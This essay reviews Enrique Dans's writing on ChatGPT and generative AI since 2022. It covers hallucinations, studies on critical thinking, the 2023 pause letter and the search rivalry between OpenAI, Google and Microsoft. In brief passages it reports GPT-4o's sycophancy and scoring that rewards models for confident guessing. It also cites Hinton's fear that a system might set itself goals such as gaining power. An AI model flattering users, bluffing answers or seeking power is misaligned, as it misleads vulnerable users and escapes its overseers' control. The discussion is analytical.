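# Enrique Dans on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

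## Who Enrique Dans is and why he welcomed generative AI

Enrique Dans is a professor of innovation at IE Business School in Madrid and one of the best-known Spanish-language commentators on technology. According to the CV on his blog, he joined the school's staff in September 1990, after finishing his MBA there, and left only to do a doctorate in management at UCLA, which he completed in 2000. His dissertation covered newspapers' move from paper to screen and the effects of information technology in small and medium firms. Most of his academic papers are on similar subjects, so he writes about AI as a business professor who follows the field rather than as someone who builds the models.

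Dans started his personal blog in February 2003 and says he has published on it every day since. He also publishes an English version on Medium. He wrote for the American edition of Forbes from 2014 to 2021 and has written for Fast Company since 2025. His weekly opinion column, "Después de la pandemia" ("After the pandemic"), runs in Invertia, the business section of the Spanish newspaper El Español, and he posts it on his blog as a PDF. He sat on El Español's board from 2015 to 2020. In August 2025 he counted about 250,000 followers on X and 71,000 readers on Medium.

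Dans has long liked new technology. He trained as a marine biologist and came to IE to prepare for building a fish farm. He told IE University's *Faculty Spotlight* that he changed direction at UCLA in the late 1990s, when he saw how fast the internet was changing everything and decided he had to understand it and teach it. "I am happy to say I was not mistaken," he added. He has compared AI with the internet ever since. He was also an adviser to BigML, a company that sells machine-learning software.

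### What OpenAI released

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. The program answers questions and carries out written requests in a conversation. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a free research preview and asked users for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. By January 2023 more than 100 million people were using it, according to Murray (2023).

ChatGPT is generative AI, which is software that produces text, images or code on request. It uses machine learning, which means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing its rules by hand. More specifically, it is a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning model trained to predict text. OpenAI took an LLM from its GPT-3.5 series and had people write sample conversations, playing both user and assistant. It then had people rank alternative replies, and adjusted the model towards the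 replies they ranked higher. The company admitted that this last stage had no "source of truth" to check answers against, and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". People usually call a fluent answer that is false or invented a hallucination.

Dans dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "machine learning" or "generative algorithms". In his May 2023 column *El futuro ecosistema de la IA*, he called the technology neither intelligent, because it only makes statistical correlations, nor artificial, because nothing is more natural than the data people generate. Much of his case against fearing AI depends on the first claim. The second is more of a joke than an argument, since things made from natural materials can still be artificial. He also has a point about vocabulary. The MIT researcher Phillip Isola told SciTechDaily that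 generative AI and other kinds of AI often use the same algorithms.

### Why he thought the change was good

Dans's enthusiasm for AI predates ChatGPT. In June 2017, after attending the OECD's annual forum for his school, he told El País, in *En inteligencia artificial nos están guiando cantos de sirena* (2017), that nobody disputed that this change was coming, "and that is good". That the change is coming doesn't show that it is good, and Dans has said far more about its coming than about why it is good.

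Dans's early reaction to ChatGPT was warm, but he worried that people would believe whatever it produced. In January 2023, in IE University's *ChatGPT and the decline of critical thinking*, he wrote that OpenAI had put large language models into a conversational setting and "dazzled the world in the process". He recommended the pleasure of making Excel documents with such an algorithm, and he was glad to see Google and Microsoft hurrying to respond: "we have innovation driving competition." Most of the rest of the essay is about his worry. He proposed teaching critical thinking and complained that schools often ban smartphones instead of showing students how to use them. He returned to the theme in *Inteligencia artificial y educación* (2025), where he described fear as societies' first reaction to a new technology.

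Dans did not give his fullest account of why the change might be good until April 2026, in *¿Cae mal la inteligencia artificial?* ("Do people dislike artificial intelligence?"). He sees nothing morally noble in preserving absurd, repetitive or alienating tasks, and the biblical sentence that people must earn their bread by the sweat of their brow has always struck him as more of a punishment than a virtue. He argues that if machines can do a growing share of human work, a society could have less compulsory work, more free time and better services. But he thinks this depends on who receives the gains, and that politics would have to secure the benefits.

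### Hinton, the open letter and inevitability

In March 2023, technologists and researchers published an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on more powerful AI systems (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). They saw the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the serious harm he thought AI could do (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). His work with two students at the University of Toronto in 2012 had laid the intellectual foundation for the systems the companies were now building. Hinton feared that machines would become more intelligent than people. His worst case was a system that begins to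 set itself objectives such as gaining power (Taylor, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*).

Dans replied on his blog the same month, in *Geoffrey Hinton y los peligros de la tecnología* (2023). He repeated what he had written about the letter in March, that "el hecho tecnológico es inevitable" (roughly, "technology is an inevitable fact"). He argued that nobody can "uninvent" a technology, and that trying to prevent its use is useless because anyone who sees an advantage in it will use it. Society can regulate it, but must first understand both its possibilities and its risks well. In his view, the danger lies in how people use it. Generative models are very sophisticated statistical correlations that serve whatever purpose people give them, and they cannot have intentions, consciousness or interests of their own. He therefore thought that many people had used Hinton's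 exit, like the letter before it, to demonise everything built on machine learning. He did not say who these people were. He did not accuse Hinton of doing this, and he passed on Hinton's clarification that he had not left in order to criticise Google.

Hinton agreed with Dans that AI development was inevitable. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said that stopping it might be rational but that the idea was naive, because companies compete with each other and so do the United States and China. The two men disagree about the danger. Dans attributed to Hinton the view that the problem lies in the use and not in the technology, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of machines that adopt goals nobody gave them. The point about intention doesn't settle the matter either, because a program could seek access or resources to help it carry out an order without being conscious.

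The inevitability argument mostly fails to answer the letter. The signatories wanted a six-month pause, which would not require anyone to uninvent the technology. Dans's own condition for regulating, that people must first understand the technology, is close to a reason for waiting. He seems to have recognised this later in the year, when he described the "decels", the camp that favours slowing down, in *La IA, los accels y los decels* (2023) as wanting a pause to study AI's effects on jobs and the world.

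In the Hinton post, Dans also recalled that Google had declined to launch products based on LaMDA, its language model, because it thought a technology with such potential needed more control. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT without worrying about its possible errors, in what he called the best Silicon Valley style. So a company could choose to hold back, but only until a competitor launched. Dans also explained that OpenAI had needed an enormous initial investment and Microsoft's cloud to build its model. A technology that only a few rich companies can develop is easier to slow down than one that anybody can copy. But he expected the cost of entry to fall, and he noted in his column on the future AI ecosystem that rivals to OpenAI's image generator had soon appeared. If he was right about the cost, a pause among the leading companies would have delayed the technology less than its supporters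 hoped.

Nuria Oliver, another Spanish specialist, opposed the pause without relying on any of this in an El País article that same May, available in English as ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She too rejected apocalyptic talk, but she called on society to take ownership of its destiny, regulate AI intelligently and stop the abusive practices of the companies behind it. I find her objection easier to defend than a law of history because it leaves the direction of the technology open to choice.

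Dans was right in 2023 about the outcome. Within days of the letter, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. Six months later the letter had more than 30,000 signatures but had not led to a pause. Its organiser, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, and that their executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom". Tegmark was blaming competition, but competitors can sometimes reach an agreement.

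In August 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported, 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter saying that society "may need the option to buy time". At least a quarter of them signed anonymously. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have also proposed limits on AI capability. The letter and the proposals don't slow development by themselves, and the race that defeated the 2023 pause could defeat them too. But the people asking now include some who build the systems and some who run OpenAI, the company that set off the race. Dans's narrower claim, that nobody can uninvent generative AI, still holds. The broader claim, that nobody can set its pace, looks much more like a bet that companies and governments will fail to agree.

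### Scoffers, parrots and an advanced prototype

Dans had less patience with people who found the technology unimpressive. *Inteligencia artificial y actitudes* (October 2024) describes users who wavered between curiosity and admiration and a desire to ridicule the technology. They provoked hallucinations or looked for mistakes, then posted the results on social media. Dans granted that this was fun and possibly necessary, but he thought it was wrong to conclude from a few failures that the algorithm would always perform badly. He argued that these products were still in development, that companies had released them early because only users could supply the data and feedback they needed, and that each version was visibly better than the last.

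OpenAI's own announcement supports his point about feedback. The company encouraged users to report bad answers and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits, which also suggests the scoffers were more useful than he allowed. Expecting the next version to be better is no reason to trust the current one with anything important.

He then criticized people who call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models string likely words together without understanding them, and people who think the models merely recombine existing information. He wrote that these people plainly do not know how the technology works, and that algorithms do think, though by different mechanisms from ours and without motivation. Dans himself had written in the earlier Hinton post that the model "simply recombines" what it finds, but he did not mention that he had changed his mind.

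A smaller shift in the same column may matter more. In 2023 Dans had written that machines could never have intentions; now he wrote that they would lack them "for a long time". He dismissed the demand to stop everything as unthinkable, because machines lack intention and so will not threaten human survival. If the absence of intention is what keeps people safe, that safety is temporary, and he did not estimate when it would end. He was more worried about people. He expected algorithms to become the most intelligent things on the planet, and feared that people less intelligent than the algorithms would put them to ugly uses.

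In December 2025 he scaled back his claim again. In *¿Y tú? ¿Cómo piensas?* (2025) ("And you? How do you think?"), Dans called today's models a first approximation and an "advanced prototype", whereas most people, he wrote, believe that AI is finished and that ChatGPT is some kind of end point. He wrote that the models build astonishing sentences without always understanding them and can sound intelligent without really thinking. He put his hopes in nested learning, a line of research he explained by describing the mind as several smaller minds that correct one another, such as one for visual patterns and another for anticipating consequences. He thought systems with such layers might reason better and remember context as well as data. He did not expect machines to think like people in the short term, and he expected the next decade to bring collaboration more than replacement.

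In under three years, his answer to whether the models think went from no to yes to not really, while his enthusiasm hardly changed. His enthusiasm seems to depend very little on what the current models are, and more on where they are heading. His favourite comparison is with the internet, which nobody twenty years ago imagined as it is today. The comparison is a fair warning against judging too early, but it is hard to test as a forecast because any failure can be counted as one more defect of the prototype.

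His view of the people who object did change. In the April 2026 column he observed that the more AI advances, the less people like it, and he thought the industry had largely earned this by threatening jobs, using so much electricity and water, and lobbying against rules. He even attacked the message that AI must accelerate and that anyone who wants to slow it down is an obstacle, though he had told supporters of a pause something similar in 2023. He still thought outright opposition was short-sighted. He wrote that people should fight over AI politically, regulate it, audit it and bind it to explicit social goals, and that their aim should be to keep others from expropriating the future, not to stop it.

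## How he explained ChatGPT's errors and the danger of trusting it

Dans explained ChatGPT's errors in an essay on critical thinking for IE University on 27 January 2023, eight weeks after the chatbot's launch. He wrote that machines are not intelligent but "simply programmed to consult databases and use statistics". An LLM answers by affinities and statistical matches, he argued, so the only way to get correct answers is to filter out whatever is unsuitable. Because filtering is hard, some answers will be partly wrong and a few will be badly wrong, even when they sound like an expert's.

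Dans also pointed out that people had started using ChatGPT as a search engine, although OpenAI had designed it for conversation. Google shows links and snippets, and the reader usually clicks through to a source for the answer, whereas ChatGPT gave a couple of paragraphs and no source. Dans believed that many people already accepted Google's first result without question, so he expected them to believe the chatbot too, even when its answer was "100% bullshit". They would then depend on a tool that others could easily use to manipulate them.

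As evidence, he recalled writing an article about the disastrous customer service of the Spanish airline Air Europa, which Google ranked at the top of its results. Several people then phoned him, convinced that he was the airline's customer service manager. He couldn't persuade them otherwise, because they took the search result as proof and concluded that he was lying.

The story doesn't prove much, because people who read the page properly had no reason to ring him. He heard only from those who misread it and couldn't know how common they were. The story also weakens his contrast between Google and ChatGPT, because the callers had a link to the source and still got it wrong. Although his title refers to a decline in critical thinking, he never identified a time when people checked more, and he even recalled the years of "this must be true because I saw it on television".

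### How a language model produces an answer

Dans was half right about the mechanism. An LLM does use statistics, but the ChatGPT of 2022 did not look its answers up in a database. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs through an enormous amount of text, has the model predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

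P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer. No term in the formula stands for whether the answer is true.

A language model always has a most probable next token, even on a subject that barely appeared in its training data, whereas a database can report that it has no matching record. *The Hallucination Problem*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, explains that developers design these models to imitate how people use language, not to serve as encyclopedias or databases. Furze (2026) points out in *What are AI hallucinations?* that the probable answer is usually also the true one when a fact is well documented. When the fact is obscure, the model writes an equally confident sentence without solid information to support it.

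Dans described the mechanism better in his Invertia column of September 2024, *El hombre que entrenaba a las máquinas* ("The man who trained the machines"). The column is about journalists, academics and other writers whom AI companies pay by the hour to answer hypothetical prompts, so that a model can learn from good examples. He wrote that the model generates its own answers rather than retrieving them from a huge library, and that the writers will never recognise their work in the output. That's mostly right, although models do sometimes repeat passages that occur often in their training data. He now explained hallucinations as answers that rest on low correlations, which is close to Furze's account. He also advised writers to take the work, because he thought it smarter to help the disruption along than to wait for it.

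*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI by Adam Kalai and colleagues, gives a more exact explanation. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, for example, so it must have learned the date in training. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get roughly a fifth or more of them wrong after that training, even if every line of the text is true.

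They also blame the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If tests deducted t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when p was greater than t. With t at 0.75, for example, a wrong answer would lose three points, and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests are rewarding them for guessing when unsure.

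Dans called hallucinations "not a bug to be patched away, but a structural limitation" in *This is AI's core architectural flaw*, published in Fast Company Middle East in January 2026. The argument about birthdays supports his claim for the basic model, but the argument about tests does not, because a model can learn to decline a question.

How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the questions and on whether the models decline to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published a comparison using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its makers chose because earlier models had got them wrong. Without web search, the older model o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong and 24% right, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and 22% right, and declined 52%. So the error rate fell by about two-thirds while the share of right answers hardly changed. Both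 are small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and the questions are deliberately hard, so 26% is not a chatbot's general error rate in late 2026.

### What the companies added to filtering

Dans's word "filter" suggests that a company removes bad answers after the model writes them. Companies do some of that, but OpenAI also used human rankings of answers to change ChatGPT's weights, and so what it writes. People can only reward what looks right to them, so they may rank a confident mistake above an honest "I don't know", or flattery above a correction.

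Web search makes a bigger difference. The software finds pages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The model then draws on sources that the user can check, though it can still misread a page or rely on one that is wrong.

Companies also train models to reason, which means writing out intermediate steps before the final answer. In a common version of this training, the model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and the training reinforces the attempts that passed. This filtering improves the model itself, which qualifies Dans's claim in the September 2024 column that training models on their own output leads to degeneration and finally collapse. That can happen when developers feed the output back indiscriminately, but they can still train models on output that has passed a reliable check. The method works best where a program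 can check whether an answer is correct, and helps much less with personal questions, such as one about a marriage.

### "Not intelligent"

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was new, so the models could not have retrieved it from a database.

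After this proof, it is hard to keep saying that machines are not intelligent because they use statistics. Statistics describes how the models work but doesn't limit what they can do. Some models are intelligent if that means solving hard problems nobody has solved before. If it means being aware or having wishes, the proof doesn't settle whether models are intelligent, but then calling a model "not intelligent" doesn't help anyone judge whether its answers are right.

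Dans made a better version of the claim in a January 2026 article, where he compared LLMs to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall and take them for the real things. He argued that the models learn about the world only through what people have written, so they produce plausible language without understanding causes, physical limits or consequences, and that more text would not fix this. He wanted developers to turn to "world models", systems that learn how an environment behaves and simulate the result of an action before taking it.

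The proof is weaker evidence against this version, because a mathematician could do a lot of work inside the cave. But Dans overstated his case when he called text the models' "only input". By January 2026 the leading chatbots also accepted images and sound, and models that write programs could run them and detect errors.

The worry about trust remains with better models and may grow. People soon learn to ignore a machine that is usually wrong, but they will find it much harder to stay alert with one that can prove a famous conjecture and still invent a reference.

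### Do people stop checking?

Dans predicted in 2023 that people would accept ChatGPT's answers uncritically. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed people who said they used generative AI at work at least once a week. They recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After they removed 14 poor responses, 319 participants remained, nearly all of them ChatGPT users. The participants described 936 tasks and said for each whether they had thought critically and whether the tool had made the thinking easier or harder.

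Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 tasks, or 59%. Those with more confidence in the AI were less likely to report it, while those with more confidence in their own ability were more likely to. Overall, participants said thinking took less effort with the tool. Dans would expect the link with confidence in the AI, but the 59% figure fits less well with his picture of people who believe whatever the machine tells them.

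The survey can't show that critical thinking has declined, though. Lee and colleagues had no comparison group without AI and no figures from before ChatGPT. They relied on what participants said about themselves after seeing examples of critical thinking. About 72% of the participants were under 35. Microsoft Research, where most of the team works, later summed up the survey by saying that people may check less when a task seems unimportant and more thoroughly when the stakes are higher. That seems sensible as long as people recognise which tasks are important.

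*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the MIT Media Lab in which 54 people wrote essays. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third used no tools. Each person did three sessions in the same group while the researchers recorded electrical activity in the brain. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without tools and those who had used no tools wrote with ChatGPT. The researchers reported that the ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. They called this effect "cognitive debt".

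The study drew a lot of attention and some sharp criticism. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They also found that the paper reports opposite quoting results for the fourth session in two different places. The MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they chose the tests or corrected for running so many. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

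One result fits Dans's contrast between ChatGPT and Google, whose page of links, in his view, leaves the reader with work to do. The search-engine group quoted from their essays about as well as the group without tools, and only the ChatGPT group did clearly worse. But people will naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write, and quoting a sentence doesn't test critical thinking.

Two papers come closer to his worry. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool to help people reflect on their use of AI, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This is evidence of what students did rather than what they said, although it concerns memory and effort more than judgement. Of all these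 findings, the closest to the case of Dans's airline callers comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

So his prediction looks partly right. AI advice can make people too sure of themselves, and students do give AI work that they would learn from doing themselves, but nobody has shown a general decline in critical thinking.

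### Sources, schools and parents

Dans proposed that chatbots should show their sources, as the search tool Perplexity already did. Users could then see whether an answer came from a scientific article, a tabloid or a sect of conspiracy theorists. He expected Google to do the same, and it did. ChatGPT can now search the web and link to pages too.

Links let people check an AI's answer but don't ensure that they will. When Lee and colleagues asked 319 participants how they had applied critical thinking, 23 described checking the sources that the AI had cited, and 114 described comparing the answer with other sources. More may have done so without mentioning it. Another possible remedy is to make users wait before they see the AI's answer. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, this reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Waiting is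 less convenient than a link, though, and companies that compete on speed have little reason to require it.

Dans expected schools and parents, not technology companies, to teach people to think. He thought parents should hesitate before handing a child a phone to keep it quiet. In his January 2025 column on education, he wrote that schools had reacted to ChatGPT by banning it, which led to a constant war between students who used it for everything and teachers who tried to catch them. He rejected both extremes, arguing that small children should not have these tools from the start, just as they should not get a calculator before they can do basic arithmetic, but that students will need to be skilled with them at work.

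In the same column he accepted that the tools can do harm. He cited a study that linked frequent, unguided use to lower scores in critical thinking, especially among young people. People with more education showed less of the damage. He proposed training teachers and bringing AI into every subject, which he described as more AI "but with sense". The link doesn't show that using AI caused the lower scores, since students who dislike checking things may also use AI most.

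His main argument was a comparison with the internet. He claimed that schools had kept it out and so produced the generations most vulnerable to false news. He offered no evidence for this, and there are other possible causes, such as the design of social networks. There is a stronger argument for teaching students about generative AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students' habits with these tools, found that neither seniority nor experience with them automatically led to more responsible use. If students don't become careful users on their own, somebody has to teach them. Some lessons may still need to exclude AI so that students do the work, so this doesn't mean it belongs in every subject.

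### From anecdotes to liability

In his 2023 essay, Dans put most of the burden on users, although he also said that search engines had a responsibility to let people check their answers. He placed more responsibility on the companies as the uses of generative AI became more serious. In November 2025, he wrote that it was no longer just a tool that "shows faults", because professionals were using it in high-stakes work.

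Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that on 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. OpenAI promised to respond constructively and told Fortune (2026) that it already had measures to protect its customers. It also faced lawsuits, including one from a Canadian woman who blamed ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide.

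Dans responded with *Los errores de ChatGPT ya no son una anécdota* (2026) ("ChatGPT's errors are no longer an anecdote"). He was surprised that the investigation had taken so long. He wrote that people had for years treated invented answers and non-existent quotations as anecdotes, but that these become a problem of responsibility when they affect hundreds of millions of users. The states were asking about personal and health data, the protection of minors, advertising and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

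Sycophancy is a different failure from hallucination, and filtering out more false statements would not fix it. Dans recalled OpenAI's admission that an update had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, and that its evaluations were not equipped to catch this before release. The update had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was meant to improve the answers but rewarded the model for pleasing people. Dans argued that a system that always agrees can reinforce a vulnerable person's false view of reality.

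He supported this with OpenAI's estimates. About 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or plans. That is 70,000 and 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. Dans was right that these are too many to call isolated cases. But the estimates count people in distress who talk to ChatGPT, and many of them would have been in distress without it. To show harm, investigators need to know what ChatGPT's replies contained and what happened to the users afterwards.

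Dans welcomed OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health specialists, which the company described in October 2025, but he asked to what extent such safeguards had existed earlier, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT. The question is fair but awkward for him, because in his 2024 column on attitudes he had defended releasing unfinished products, arguing that companies needed feedback from users. By 2026 he was asking who should be held responsible when those users were harmed.

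In the 2026 post he wrote that every technology makes mistakes, and that the deeper issue was how many people now rely on these systems for medical, professional and emotional questions. He also pointed to a recent case in Germany over Google's Gemini, which he thought had moved the debate from who produces false information to who should bear the consequences. This fits his view that hallucinations are structural. If a company knows it can't remove all the errors, it can hardly claim that any particular kind of error was a surprise. It can still argue that it warned people and took reasonable precautions, and a subpoena doesn't settle these questions.

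## How he read the contest between OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Dans set out his view of the contest in early 2023, in a post about the "code red" that Google declared over ChatGPT. The Good Men Project, an American online magazine, republished the English version without a date. In the post, Dans mentions that Google had asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to join meetings about the problem. The New York Times reported those meetings on 20 January, according to Edwards (2023), in *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight*. Dans therefore probably wrote the post that day or soon after. He described a Google chatbot as still only a plan, which suggests he wrote before Google announced Bard on 6 February.

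Grant and Metz revealed the "code red" in The New York Times in December 2022 and attributed it to Google's management. Pichai later said he wasn't the one who used the phrase, but Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny the code red had happened.

### Why Google let a newcomer go first

Google already had the technology. A few months before ChatGPT came out, it had made headlines with LaMDA, which one of its engineers claimed was self-aware. Dans called it a mystery that Google had not followed this up. He suggested that the company feared LaMDA's answers would damage its reputation, so it put the project on hold. OpenAI was a relative newcomer and had less to lose than Google, which dominated search.

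In his May post on Hinton, he gave a kinder explanation, that Google thought the technology needed more control. The timing fits his first explanation better. Language models did not become much safer between November 2022 and January 2023, when Google was reportedly preparing a conversational version of its search engine and 20 related products. But by then millions of people had tried a competitor's chatbot, and Google's caution had started to look like weakness.

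Dans's post leaves out money, which may be the stronger reason for Google's hesitation. Google's search business was worth $149 billion when ChatGPT appeared, and it depends on advertisements around the results. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for them. In October 2026 Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said of the conversational version of its search that "monetization in AI Mode is lower" (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*). So Google would have had a reason to hesitate even if LaMDA had never made a mistake, while OpenAI had no search revenue to protect.

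Microsoft had a smaller role in Dans's account. It had supported OpenAI early on and was hinting that it would build ChatGPT into many of its products, including its search engine, Bing. By later in 2023, it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune.

Bing gained little from this. At Google's antitrust trial in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put Bing's share of the search market at about 3% after more than ten years of effort. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this in *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), relaying a story from The Verge. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz put the share at 5% in November 2026, in a post quoted in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Microsoft may still profit as a supplier, because ChatGPT's web search probably relies heavily on Bing.

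By November 2025 Dans was writing about a different Microsoft strategy, which was to build AI agents into Windows 11. These agents use a model to carry out tasks with several steps, and they could act on the user's files. Dans called the move strategic and risky.

### Three kinds of search

The most useful part of the "code red" post sorts searches by what the user wants:

- **Navigational:** the user wants a particular page. dsivakumar, in *ChatGPT and Search*, gives the example of someone in the United States who types "delta" to reach the airline's website.
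- **Transactional:** the user is deciding what to buy, for example by typing "best washing machine for a small flat".
- **Informational:** the user wants to learn something or get an answer, such as tomorrow's weather or how carbon sequestration works.

Dans thought ChatGPT, despite its many limitations, could compete for informational searches. He added that it might also be ready to compete for transactional ones, as users asked it to compare products.

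He didn't explain the order, but it makes sense. Someone who wants to understand carbon sequestration can use a paragraph of explanation. Someone buying a washing machine needs current prices, which the first ChatGPT couldn't look up because it had no internet access. Someone looking for an airline's website only needs the link, and a conversation would slow them down.

The order also matters for Google's revenue, since advertisers pay a lot to reach people who are about to buy something. Google could lose many questions about carbon sequestration without losing much money, but it would lose far more if people started asking a chatbot which washing machine to buy.

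### ChatGPT as a search engine in 2026

On 2 November 2026, at a dinner OpenAI hosted in New York, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that its search-like queries had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume. The growth he described was mostly in informational searches, such as looking up people, places and things, or asking about health and finance, where users need up-to-date facts.

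The fraction is hard to check because Fry gave no figure for Google, no period and no region. He also defined a search both as any question for which ChatGPT goes to the web and as "basically anything" that a user would once have taken to a traditional search engine. These definitions don't match, because ChatGPT often searches the web unasked, and Fry left out requests to define a term, which people have typed into Google for years.

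Outside estimates are lower. In February 2026 Ahrefs, which sells software for search marketing, estimated that ChatGPT received about 12% as many traditional search queries as Google. seoClarity, another company in the same business, estimated 7.5%. Ahrefs could also reach nearly a fifth by dividing 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 by about 13.7 billion Google searches, but that counts every prompt, including requests to write an email or fix a program.

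ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of the queries that the marketing company Semrush analysed, according to Fernandez (2026), in *¿ChatGPT alcanza el 20 % de las búsquedas en Google?*. As a rough estimate, ChatGPT would need almost 8 billion prompts a day at that rate to reach a fifth of 13.7 billion searches, or about three times its count in July 2025. ChatGPT's use has grown since then, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it counts each web search separately when one reply involves several, so Fry's claim could be true by his own definition. For the kind of searches Dans had in mind, about a tenth looks better supported.

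Google's search business has kept growing in the meantime. Pichai said in October 2026 that queries were growing at their fastest yearly rate in five years. Search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion in the third quarter, although it had grown faster earlier in the year. ChatGPT may be taking searches from Google, but people also seem to be asking more questions overall.

OpenAI's figures for Spain fit Dans's forecast well. Qué!'s *ChatGPT buscador España* (2026) reports that looking for information accounts for more than 25% of ChatGPT's use there, and that writing's share fell from 35% to 18% in two years. These are shares of total use, so Spaniards may be writing with it as much as ever while asking it many more questions.

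The European Union now treats ChatGPT as a search engine too. Qué!'s *ChatGPT se convierte en buscador de gran tamaño para la UE* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Brussels had designated it a very large search engine. OpenAI had four months to comply with the relevant parts of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the decision confirms that ChatGPT's search is widely used there but doesn't confirm Fry's fraction.

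There is less evidence about transactional searches. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show pictures of sponsored goods and services in ChatGPT, and Fry said that its annualized advertising revenue had passed $1 billion within 200 days. Advertisers evidently believe that people make buying decisions there, but $1 billion is only about 0.4% of what Google's search business earns a year at its current rate. Semrush found that 21.6% of the traffic leaving ChatGPT in an American sample went to Google. This suggests that many people still use both, though it doesn't show what they did on Google.

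### Google's models and its answers

Dans was right about the threat to Google but underestimated how well it would respond. In his column *Algoritmos y basura* (2024), he wrote that Google had started before any of its rivals but ended up with an apparently inferior product, and that its management was appallingly bad. He was reacting to a conversation in which Google's model, Gemini, told a university student that he was a burden on society and asked him to die. The student had been using it for an assignment about older people's finances.

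Dans thought Gemini produced more nonsense than any of its rivals, such as advice to put glue on pizza or eat stones, because Google had trained it on the whole web in its index, and the web had turned into rubbish. He thought Google had feared this kind of embarrassment when it held LaMDA back.

The argument has a gap, because Google's rivals also trained their models on enormous numbers of web pages, and a company with more pages to choose from can be more selective. The advice about glue may not have come from training. Google's search engine gave it in a summary of search results, and such a summary can repeat a joke that the software has just found on a page.

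A year later Google had one of the best models in the world. At its launch in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Google's long experience, data and money seem to have mattered more than Dans thought.

Google also added source links to its AI summaries, as Dans had expected in 2023, but few people use them. A Pew Research Center study found that users clicked on them about 1% of the time (Ara, 2025), though Google rejects the figure. ChatGPT's links don't seem to attract many clicks either. According to Fernandez, Comscore's data on American desktop users showed a click to an outside page in 5.2% of ChatGPT sessions. This rate isn't comparable to Pew's, since a session can contain many answers.

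The links did not satisfy Dans. In April 2026 he published a post whose title translates as "Google, artificial intelligence and the day the search engine decided to stop being neutral". He wrote that Google had spent years building a global cognitive habit, in which searching meant trusting the information as well as finding it.

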